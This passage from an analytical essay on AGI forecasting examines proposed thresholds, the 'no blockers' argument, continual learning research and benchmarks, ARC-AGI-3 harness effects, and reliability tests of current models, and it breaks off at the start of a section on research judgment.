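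The last mistake shows how small a missing component can be. Backpropagation sends a correction backwards through the network and multiplies it at each layer by the slope of the layer's nonlinear function. The usual S-shaped function has a slope of at most ¼, so after ten layers the correction can shrink by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million, unless large connection strengths make up for it. The replacement, max(0, x), which anyone could have programmed in 1986, has a slope of 1 whenever its input is positive.

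Hinton made his list in hindsight, although others had written about parts of it earlier. Moravec had written about computing power and Li's group about data, and Sepp Hochreiter had analysed the shrinking corrections in a 1991 thesis. Finding all four causes by experiment would have been hard, because fixing one would have brought little improvement while the others remained. A researcher in 1990 who tried a better function on a slow computer with a few thousand pictures could reasonably have concluded that the function didn't matter.

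### The missing threshold for AGI

Kao could use the telephone network to work out how well glass fibre had to perform, and Bar-Hillel could use the human translators already at work to set a similar threshold for machine translation. AGI has no existing system that researchers could use to set such a threshold.

This is why Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman could announce in September 2026 that AGI had arrived without anyone being able to show that they were right or wrong. The AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed and found that no empirical test is generally accepted. The proposals include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid to do. Steve Wozniak's coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's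 kitchen. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, responded to Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had proposed. A system should complete at least eight of them. Any of these tests could serve as a threshold, but they require different components. The coffee test, for example, requires a robot with hands, which the imitation game does not.

People can even agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether anything is missing. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI arrived with the first large language models. He treats generality and skill as separate qualities, so he considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and those early models general but barely articulate. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term "AGI", thinks a truly intelligent system should learn far more from far less reading. By his definition, AI still lacks a component that Agüera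 y Arcas's definition doesn't require.

Definitions also have a large effect on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of the 69-year difference is the time employers would take to adopt the machines. The paper also finds that people who share a definition, and even an employer and the same data, still often reach very different conclusions about timing.

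A forecaster can still base a threshold on a system that already exists. One example is an AI that can do an accounting firm's work at half the cost, with no more errors than the firm's clients now accept. This threshold specifies a price and an error rate, and the clients would notice if the AI failed. The forecaster could then say which components are missing, but only for accounting.

### If nobody can name an obstacle

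Some people argue that AGI must be close because they can no longer think of anything in its way. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an AI alignment researcher, calls this the "no blockers" intuition in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. He objects that a bridge stands because someone worked out how to make it carry a load, not merely because nobody can see what would stop it, and that people who have never built a bridge may not know what they have left out.

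Benson-Tilsen grants that the inference sometimes works. Animal breeders succeed without understanding genes, and an engineer designing a variation on a familiar machine can usually expect it to work unless a specific problem appears. But breeders start with animals that evolution made and the engineer starts with earlier designs, while nobody has a working AGI to vary. He also considers the argument that so many people are trying to build AGI that someone will find whatever is missing. That may be true, but it is a reason to expect more discoveries, not to think that none are needed.

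He makes a similar objection to people who say "we just need X", where X might be memory, self-play or continual learning. A laboratory may produce something that fits the description but is much weaker than what people had in mind. For example, the game-playing program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but children's play is far richer. Cyc supports his point, because Lenat said that AI needed a million axioms before it could learn by reading, and Cyc still did not learn that way once it had them.

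Benson-Tilsen debated the question with Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski conceded that language models probably had weaknesses nobody had yet described. But he compared AI research to a game of whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, in which researchers don't need to foresee every obstacle because they can see when a system fails and try again. He pointed out that laboratories had already changed their methods when progress slowed, first by training models on human feedback and then by training them to reason step by step.

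Demski also argued that AI doesn't need every human ability to speed up AI research. He said even a system with little creativity could help people combine existing ideas that nobody had found time to implement together. He worried that critics were making a "god-of-the-gaps" argument, in which "creativity" comes to mean whatever AI cannot yet do. He compared the situation to water rising behind a dam. The water had been only an inch deep for a long time but had now risen to several feet, and he didn't think the top looked far away.

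Benson-Tilsen replied that the recent trend came from tapping a new source, the supply of human writing. Language models had already largely absorbed it, so he saw no reason to extend the trend. He gave the leading laboratories' existing line of work less than a 4% chance of producing AGI by 2030. Demski initially put the chance of superintelligence by then at about 50%, but lowered it to about 30% after noticing that his argument allowed time for only one or two more major changes in training.

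Demski's retry argument is better evidence that researchers will eventually remove the obstacles than that they will do so soon. By his count, laboratories had made a major change about once every two years. At that pace, one more change would take until 2027 and ten more would take until 2045. The date depends on how many obstacles remain, which nobody knows, and on whether AI speeds up the search, as Demski expected it to.

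Language models seem to have since overcome one weakness he described. In 2025 he said that when he asked them to prove new theorems, their proofs usually contained a basic logical error, and that newer models only made the errors harder to spot. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The company said that an internal model had generated the proof and that GPT-6 Astra had then formalised and verified it. This favours Demski's view that laboratories can fix a weakness once someone has pointed it out. It is weaker evidence about Benson-Tilsen's own predictions that language models would not soon invent many concepts that mathematicians find interesting, do insightful science on their own, or perform as well with 300 times less training data.

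### How much silence is worth

The "no blockers" inference isn't worthless, because people do sometimes notice what is missing. Suppose a forecaster starts out 70% sure that AI lacks some component, and thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody would have named it by now. If nobody has named anything, Bayes' rule gives

P(missing | silence) = (0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3) = 54%

Suppose there is only a 20% chance that somebody would have named a missing component. If nobody has, the forecaster should lower the probability that something is missing only slightly, from 70% to (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3), or 65%.

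This calculation assumes that nobody ever names a false gap, so silence is certain if nothing is missing. The assumption is unrealistic, but relaxing it may not change these two figures. If people are equally likely to name a false gap whether or not a real one exists, silence is rarer but is still equally strong evidence that nothing is missing.

Silence is also weakest as evidence about the components likely to take longest. Popper's argument suggests that people will struggle to name a component that depends on a concept they don't have. Suppose the 70% consists of a 35% chance that AI needs more of something familiar, such as memory, and a 35% chance that it needs a new concept. If people would have named the familiar component with 80% probability and the new concept with 20%, silence lowers the chance of a missing familiar component from 35% to 11% but raises the chance of a missing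 concept from 35% to 43%.

The handful of famous cases above is not enough to estimate the right percentages. In practice, forecasters also always have some possible blockers to consider, because researchers publish many lists of what AI lacks. A forecaster who sees no blockers has usually read these lists and judged the items unimportant or nearly solved, a judgement that needs its own evidence.

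### Whether an unsolved list puts AGI far away

Researchers can name things AI still lacks without believing that AGI is distant. In a January 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, named several, including reasoning, long-term memory and hierarchical planning (breaking a plan into smaller plans). He also wanted AI to invent scientific hypotheses, not just prove existing ones, and asked whether a system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. He said systems were still "pretty far away" from this, then estimated that AGI was "probably three to five years away."

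*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the list of what is missing is inconsistent with the date given for AGI. It points out that the listed problems are decades old, with papers on hierarchical reinforcement learning going back to the early 1990s. A commenter replied that people don't agree on a definition of AGI, and distrusted predictions from companies with so much at stake.

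Hassabis's list doesn't justify his date, because it gives functions without thresholds and includes little about how anyone will achieve them. For the same reason, it doesn't justify a much later date. The knowledge of the world that Bar-Hillel identified as missing remained a problem for about sixty years, and then language models supplied most of it within a few years. A forecaster in 2015 could have pointed out that the problem was fifty-five years old and still have been badly wrong about how much longer it would last. Cyc shows that a field may also never need to complete the item on its list.

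The post also mentions that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. He was wrong about the date, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. A missed deadline is a better reason to distrust a forecaster's dates than to think the predicted ability is far off.

A named gap isn't strong evidence that something is missing if people would name gaps whether or not anything was. The table shows the chance that something is missing after somebody has named at least one gap, again assuming a 70% chance beforehand.

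| Chance that people name a false gap | If they would name a real gap 50% of the time | If they would name a real gap 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 78% | 74% |
| 90% | 71% | 70% |

Someone in AI always has a list of missing components, so a forecaster learns almost nothing from the fact that one exists. The forecaster has to judge, for each item, whether AGI by some stated definition could be achieved without it.

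The forum post suggests forecasting each item separately, and its author expects that this would make most people's timelines longer. It probably would, but partly because people would wrongly multiply the probabilities as if the items were independent. Suppose AGI needs five abilities and each has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If a single advance would supply all of them, the chance is 50%. A shared solution raises the chance of success when a technology needs several components at once, whereas a shared dependency lowers it when a component has several possible routes. So besides estimating when AI will learn to plan and when it will form good hypotheses, a forecaster has to estimate how likely it is to form good hypotheses once it can plan.

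## Continual learning as a candidate missing component

Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience after deployment, without losing earlier abilities. A new human video editor gets better over six months by learning what the client likes, but a language model doing the same job would end with the weights it started with, unless its developer replaced it. Continual learning is worth judging on its own because several people have predicted when it will arrive and researchers have begun to test for it.

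### Weights, context and notes

A language model's knowledge is in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit in the network affects the others. Training adjusts the weights, and developers freeze them before release. The model can still pick things up during a session, because what it writes also depends on its context window, the text it can take in at once, which includes the session so far. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote essays with a model, its first few suggestions were bad, but they improved after he showed it his own rewrites. The model lost everything it had picked up about his style when the session ended.

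Context windows are large but limited. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold about two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 25 novels. Products get around the limit by saving notes. Anthropic's Claude keeps information from past chats in a separate database and looks it up when needed. Its coding version, Claude Code, condenses a long session into a summary. Patel complains that Claude Code would then undo improvements they had worked out together, because the summary left out the reason for them.

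Patel doubts that better notes would solve the problem. He imagines teaching the saxophone by letting a beginner try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next beginner. Nobody will learn the saxophone by reading instructions, however good they are. The analogy works best for skills that a model lacks altogether. A professional saxophonist can join a new band after reading a page of notes. Similarly, a model that already edits video competently may need only a client's preferences, many of which fit on a page.

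### Catastrophic forgetting

The obvious alternative is to keep training the model while people use it, but that risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old abilities. According to Transformer, researchers first observed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

A network with two weights can show how forgetting happens. Suppose the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), so training sets w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0. Task B is to output 3 for the input (1, 1). The network currently outputs 1, so training raises both weights equally until w₁ is 2 and w₂ is 1. The network then does task B correctly but outputs 2 for task A. Weights of 1 and 2 would have done both tasks, so the network had enough capacity. It forgot task A because nothing in the training for task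 B preserved the old answer.

Mixing old examples with new ones therefore helps, but every update then takes more compute. Another common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. These adapters take up little storage, though Transformer notes that they can't handle large changes of skill.

### Four forecasts

Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" in June 2025. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools for his podcast and rated language models five out of ten at simple jobs such as tidying transcripts, but he still hired people because they improved. He thought that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. He saw no obvious way to add continual learning to existing models, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job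 as well as a human does.

On 30 July 2025, in Big Technology Podcast's *AI’s Potential, OpenAI Rivalry, GenAI Business, Doomerism*, Dario Amodei answered that there was "maybe some evidence" that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". (Transformer's version of the quotation drops the "maybe".) He cited reasoning, which had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, until reinforcement learning overcame it. Patel, writing about AI that operates a computer, had drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the same episode. It took about two years to get from GPT-4 to OpenAI's first reasoning model, although the idea behind it looks simple in retrospect. The point applies to continual learning too. If continual learning is as easy as reasoning was, and serious work on it began in mid-2025, the precedent suggests it would arrive around mid-2027.

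Amodei also argued that AI could transform the economy without continual learning. Ten million Nobel prizewinners who could not absorb any new information would still make many discoveries in biology. And he saw no reason in principle why a context window could not hold 100 million words, roughly what he said a person hears in a lifetime. (Over eighty years that is only about 23 minutes of speech a day, so he probably understated a lifetime's listening, but it would still be far more than six months on a job.)

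Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, went further than Amodei and predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. One reader of Patel's post, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, put the even-odds date at the end of 2028. He expected AI to be doing much of AI research by then, so an advance that had seemed likely to arrive in 2032 would come within months.

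| Forecast | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Patel, June 2025 | AI that learns any white-collar job as well as a human | 2032, even odds |
| Reader's reply to Patel | The same | End of 2028, even odds |
| Douglas, quoted by Transformer | A "satisfying" solution | 2026 |
| Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast, early 2026 | Continual learning | "Good chance" within one or two years |

Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed agree with Patel that continual learning is missing, but they don't agree that anyone should add it to a language model. In Sequoia Capital's interview, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its approximations for as long as it runs. Sutton finds the term "continual learning" odd because, to him, "all learning is continual." Their company, Oak Lab, aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops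 learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

### A score of zero

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, measures the gap by comparing AI with the thinking abilities of a well-educated adult. Its ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of human test results, and each is worth ten points out of 100. One domain, long-term memory storage, divides its points into three parts: four for linking pieces of information, three for remembering the gist of stories and events, and three for exact recall. The tester presents the material in one session and asks about it in a new one, with external tools such as internet search turned off. In one example, the tester teaches the AI a named cipher and asks it to use the cipher after 48 hours' worth of other experiences.

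GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on every part. A zero shows that a component is below its threshold, but not how far below. On the logarithmic scale used for genome costs, the gap would be infinite, which nobody considers a realistic measure of the problem's difficulty. The score also depends on the test's rules. A product that saves notes between sessions could presumably remember a cipher, so the zero is better evidence about the model's own memory than about what a user can get done.

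Remembering is also only part of learning. The essay *Continual Learning* gives the example of a home robot that can't recall which plants it watered last week. A database would fix that but would not make the robot better at looking after plants, which requires drawing general lessons from the ones that died.

### Testing whether agents improve

A test of continual learning has to separate what a system learned on the job from what it already knew. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. If r is the average reward, then

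gain = (r with experience − r from fresh starts) / (maximum r − r from fresh starts)

If the maximum score is 1, a system that averages 0.4 from fresh starts and 0.55 with experience has a gain of 25%, because its improvement of 0.15 is a quarter of the possible 0.6.

The benchmark has six series of tasks. In one, the system answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with confusing names and inconsistent units, such as prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for other goods. The reward is higher when the system uses fewer exploratory queries, so remembering how the database works helps it score better. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the system has learned becomes wrong. Experts in each domain checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

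| How the system kept its experience | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gain with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 25.4% | 20.1% |
| Coding agent that condenses its history | 23.9% | 14.6% |
| Notepad the model writes itself | 18.2% | 7.8% |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves facts | – | 20.2% |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | – | 8.6% |

The simplest method, which keeps everything, had the largest average gain, at 25.4%. Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the notepads and ACE, which also cost the most, but Mem0 did as well as plain context with the same model. Results varied widely between tasks. Systems learned to predict sales and track radio transmitters, but even the best system gained very little in poker, software engineering or comparing medical studies. A common failure was to form a wrong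 belief early and keep it despite feedback.

Asawa and colleagues tested no methods that update weights, so their figures show only how well the workarounds perform. A method of the kind Patel has in mind could do much better or much worse.

A benchmark can also fail to detect learning if its earlier tasks contain nothing useful for later ones. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built controlled sequences in which later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or working methods, and compared them with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee this. The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from bad ones, while the controlled ones showed more clearly which designs picked up new lessons. On ordinary sequences and separate test tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made agents worse. This matters for real jobs, which also don't guarantee that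 later tasks can reuse earlier work.

### No trend to extrapolate

As of December 2026, no published series of scores appears to show lasting learning improving on a single test. Researchers have instead kept producing new tests, and scores on one can't extend a trend from another. *ContinualSkillBench* puts agents through 100 connected subtasks in each of five domains and finds that working through them in order usually helps, by amounts that vary widely. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 ladders of five assignments each, covering 89 professional roles.

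Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard lists 12 systems, with the same models at the top as in the original results. Newer models did not do better within those original results either. With the whole history in context, Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, gained 19.5%, less than Claude Sonnet 4.6 from February. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from March, gained 6.2%, compared with 16.4% for Gemini 3 Flash from the previous December. These models differ in size and purpose and the margins of error are wide, so this is weak evidence that learning is stagnating and certainly no evidence of a rising trend. Epoch AI has measured whether models improve from one playthrough of a card game to the next. This might have become a useful series, but since September 2026 Epoch has analysed the results internally instead of publishing charts.

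The nearest thing to a trend comes from the company ByteDance. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 12 hours to work on each of 134 tasks and found that average performance closely followed a curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets the steepness. The fitted curves put GPT-5.4 at 25% after one hour and 39% after twelve, and its successor, GPT-5.5, at 31% and 48%. About two-thirds of GPT-5.5's lead at twelve hours was already there after one, so the lead may come more from general skill than from learning. The test also ends after 12 hours and doesn't show whether anything the model learned would carry over to another task.

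*Continual Learning* concludes that nobody can predict when an ability will appear if it has shown no measurable progress, and that confident AGI dates are therefore an illusion. That goes a little too far, since someone who knew that a working method was about to be released could predict its arrival without any trend. But the lack of measurable progress is a good reason to distrust a date based on the general pace of AI progress. Measurements that have stayed at zero give even less warning of a change than sequencing costs did in 2007.

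### Four routes and a shared weakness

The simplest route is to improve external memory and leave the weights unchanged, but memories can interfere with each other too. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes how an instruction learned while fixing one type of program can hurt an agent's work on another. Storing lessons separately for each type of task raised average performance by 0.063 over a shared memory and by 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory therefore scored 0.008 lower than the agent without updates.

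Another route is to update some weights during use. Google's Titans design, from December 2024, attaches a small memory network to a frozen main model, and the small network adjusts its weights when something surprising happens. A more modest version trains ordinary weights at intervals. *Cortex* (2026) requires such an update to preserve the benefit of what the model learned from a text after the developer removes that text, without harming the model's other abilities.

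Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025, divides a network into layers that change at different speeds. The fast layers absorb new information at once, while the slow ones change little, which protects older knowledge. The brain may do something similar, with the hippocampus storing new memories quickly and the neocortex learning gradually. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks, but it had at most 1.3 billion parameters, perhaps a thousandth as many as a leading model. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less." Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, also doubted that the method was enough.

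Sutton and Javed's approach is continual backpropagation. A network that trains for a long time on changing tasks can gradually lose its ability to learn, partly because many of its units stop being useful. Continual backpropagation repeatedly gives new random weights to a few of the least useful units. This addresses the loss of the ability to learn, which is a different problem from forgetting. Sutton thinks the ideas behind it can cure forgetting as well, but resetting units that seem useless could erase a skill the system rarely needs.

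These routes store lessons in different places and face some different obstacles. For instance, updating weights for each customer makes a model expensive to run. Patel estimates in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when one set of weights produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. An individual with personal weights might need a hundred times as much computing for the same work. Saved notes don't have this problem, and small adapters largely avoid it.

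But every route needs a way to decide which lessons to keep. If a client rejects a video, the system has to work out whether the music was wrong, the cut was too long or the client was in a bad mood. A wrong answer does harm whether it is stored in a text file or in the weights. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tests this problem on simulated household tasks, with a model rewriting its notes up to a hundred times. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, Wang (2026) found that successive improvements to an agent built on each other only when the process also checked for damage to what already worked.

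The four routes are therefore much less independent than they look, and by the formula for parallel routes, counting them as four separate chances would make the forecast too optimistic. AI may still be getting better at meeting the shared requirement. In a reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI learns on the job worse than people because it is worse at judging whether its own work went well and learns less from each example. He considers both to be matters of degree and thinks AI is improving at both. If he is right, several of the routes could start working at about the same time.

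### A threshold for on-the-job learning

Patel's video editor example is the closest anyone in this dispute has come to stating a threshold. In June 2025 he asked for an AI that, after six months, would understand his preferences, his channel and his audience as well as a human editor would. When he interviewed Amodei in early 2026, he used a version that is easier to check. He asked when he would have no preference between a human editor and an AI if each had worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, and was at least 95% sure it would happen within ten.

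Someone could test this by having both edit the same episodes and asking Patel to choose between the edits without knowing who made them. The test covers only one job and one client. It also measures only how well the finished worker edits, so an AI could pass without continual learning. Amodei described such a system, which would read the old interviews, the audience's comments and the history of past edits, and then do the job from its context window.

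A threshold for continual learning itself could be based on how many corrections it takes to stop a mistake. If a human editor has to be told twice and an AI has to be told twenty times, the AI needs ten times as many corrections. Researchers could track that gap from one model to the next, which they can't do with the zeros in *A Definition of AGI*. They would still have to check that the AI hadn't become worse at something else.

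### Douglas's forecast in December 2026

With less than four weeks of 2026 left, Douglas's forecast looks wrong. In June, Asawa and colleagues called continual learning an open problem. In August, Patel was still writing about what would change once it worked. In October, *Cortex* proposed a way to test whether a model could move a lesson from its context into its weights. In November, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) examined how experience from one machine-learning project affects an agent's work on the next.

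This evidence covers only public systems. Patel says Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it in June, so a laboratory that solved the problem this autumn might not show it until 2027. "Satisfying" is also vague enough for Douglas to argue that good memory files and long contexts qualify. Even ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* uses "continual learning" for carrying lessons from one level of a game to the next, a far easier standard than six months in a job. Amodei's forecast of one or two years remains open until early 2028.

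### Memory files and frequent retraining

AI might also succeed without continual learning, by combining saved notes with frequent retraining. Coding is the best evidence for this. Amodei said in early 2026 that some engineers at Anthropic no longer wrote any code themselves, and that he rarely heard complaints that Claude didn't know a codebase, because it could read the codebase into its context. Patel replied that code is unusual, since most of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. Both points seem right, which suggests that AI is most likely to do without continual learning in jobs that leave thorough records.

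Notes clearly help an agent that would otherwise have no memory. *SCLATE* (2026) compared memory setups across ten models and found that every setup beat having no memory. Adding a separate memory system to an agent's built-in one helped less reliably, and lowered the score in 11 of 50 comparisons. The gain over no memory is compatible with the poor results of notepads in Continual Learning Bench, because that benchmark compared them with keeping the entire history. In a job that lasts months, the entire history may not fit in the model's context.

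Retraining could capture some of what notes leave out. The coding company Cursor has updated its Composer model from users' sessions as often as every five hours. *AI 2027* imagined developers doing this weekly and then daily, with more and more data from real jobs, until something better replaced the makeshift version. Patel also expected a "broken early version" well before the real thing. Frequent retraining works best for lessons that many users share, since a preference that matters to only one client is hard to put into a model that serves millions.

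The laboratories' spending might indicate how near they think a solution is. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observes that the laboratories pay for training environments that teach models to use web browsers and Excel, and argues that this would be pointless if a human-like learner were close. But companies often improve an old method while developing its replacement. Chipmakers, for example, kept refining optical lithography throughout the years they were funding EUV.

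Whether a bypass counts as success depends on the definition of AGI. Under the Hendrycks definition, a system with no long-term memory storage can't score above 90%, and the paper describes it as having a form of amnesia. But a firm that wants its accounts done at half the price has no reason to care whether the AI remembers last year's audit or looks it up.

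## Other candidate gaps between current AI and AGI

Continual learning is only one of the abilities that people say AI lacks. Four others are learning in unfamiliar environments, reliability (above all with pictures), research judgment, and an understanding of the physical world. An accounting firm, for example, may not care whether its AI remembers last year's audit or looks it up, but it will care if the AI misreads one invoice in thirty. For each ability, as for continual learning, it helps to ask whether there is a threshold, how large the gap is, whether it is shrinking, and how many separate ways there are to close it.

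### Learning in unfamiliar environments

The unfamiliar environments in ARC-AGI-3 are turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Before launch, the organisation ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of actions for each level among the people who finished it. An AI that solves a level but needs many more actions than this median scores lower.

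This threshold is better than most in AI because it comes from people doing the same task, but it is stricter than ordinary human performance. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

Scores rose extremely fast. ARC Prize scored Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, at 0.18% and GPT-5.5 at 0.43%. By July GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. A forecaster in July who assumed that the gain in percentage points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol would repeat would have expected the next model to score about 15%. But a score between 0% and 100% often changes more steadily when measured by the ratio p/(1 − p), where p is the score. This ratio grew about twentyfold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and another twentyfold increase gives a score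 of about 62%. Two points can't establish a trend, so the close match is partly luck, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of scale.

### A gap in the test setup

The harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game and passes back its moves. OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the official harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

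OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning, and the other, compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses and found a similar effect. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and uses compaction. The second run also cost less, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

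With the standard harness, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning effort setting. With the other harness, every setting scored at least 96.7%, even "none". If that setting leaves little hidden reasoning to preserve, then better handling of the long game record must explain much of the improvement.

So GPT-6 Astra could learn the games, but was much worse at learning them from its own notes. Whether that counts as a missing component depends on the threshold. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed with the standard harness, which also allows a fair comparison between companies' models. But the human testers, who had no notepad, kept their train of thought between moves, so in that respect the second harness is closer to the conditions they played under. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends testing a whole system with its built-in tools, but concedes that a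 model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

Before the launch, ARC Prize also predicted that AI would keep needing more actions than people even when it solved a game. With its reasoning state preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had therefore named a gap with a measurable threshold, and it closed by September 2026.

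It seems a model can gain this ability by writing notes, keeping its reasoning state, or building software. In a third harness that let it run code, GPT-6 Astra wrote a maze solver for one game, then added programs for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols. These routes aren't independent, since they all require the model to infer the rules, which GPT-6 Astra evidently can do.

ARC Prize said at the launch that a full score would not prove that an AI was AGI, and repeated this after GPT-6 Astra got one. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and these games cover a small part of that. Their rules are deterministic and their goals are fixed, whereas the goals of a real job may be vague or change. A low score on such a test can show that something is missing, but a full score rules out only the gap that the test measures.

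Learning a game while playing it is also different from improving over many games. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July, before GPT-6 Astra, that models showed little sign of getting better at the board game Earthborne Rangers by playing it repeatedly. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, write that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at base difficulty. That progress came from newer models replacing older ones, not from a model improving through repeated play.

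### Reliability and visual perception

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people should find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues started from mistakes that people had posted on social media, and used a trial set of 500 questions to identify 23 narrow skills. They then wrote new questions for each skill and accepted only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four attempts. Each question also had to be easy to explain, require no expertise and make a failure look absurd. The final exam covers 20 skills and groups its questions into families of four, with each family built around one of the original questions.

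The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. On a stricter measure, which requires a model to be right across repeated attempts and across the variants in a question family, they scored between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. They could solve every family when given four attempts, so they had the abilities the exam tests but didn't use them reliably.

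Suppose a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the model would pass 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The best models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster on particular questions. Clustered errors are easier to find and train away than random ones, but taking the most common of several answers won't help much on questions the model usually gets wrong.

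How reliable an AI has to be depends on the job. If a job has 20 steps and each has an independent 3% chance of a fatal error, the AI finishes it correctly 54% of the time. To finish a 100-step job 95% of the time, it can make only about one such error in 2,000 steps, unless it catches and corrects its mistakes. The exam doesn't measure how often an AI would correct itself, because it uses single questions rather than long jobs.

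The exam also understates how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions, because its writers kept only questions that some model had failed. People aren't perfectly reliable either. On SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 text questions, including many trick ones, nine people averaged 83.7%. Its makers used to write that human reasoning "still surpasses" the best models, one of which had scored 81.9%, but they have since crossed those words out. Perfect consistency may be the right threshold for software that runs unattended, but it is a higher standard than people meet.

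Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*. That percentage depends partly on how many of the questions involve pictures, so it isn't an error rate. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text and symbols, which is a more useful finding. Models overcame many of their earlier weaknesses by reasoning for longer, but that apparently doesn't work well here. This makes sense if the model missed the relevant detail in the image, because then it can't reason about that detail. Developers could instead train on more images or let the model crop and enlarge parts of a picture. These approaches are fairly independent of each other, but the exam came out in November 2026 and can't yet show whether either is closing the gap.

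### Research judgment in TasteVal

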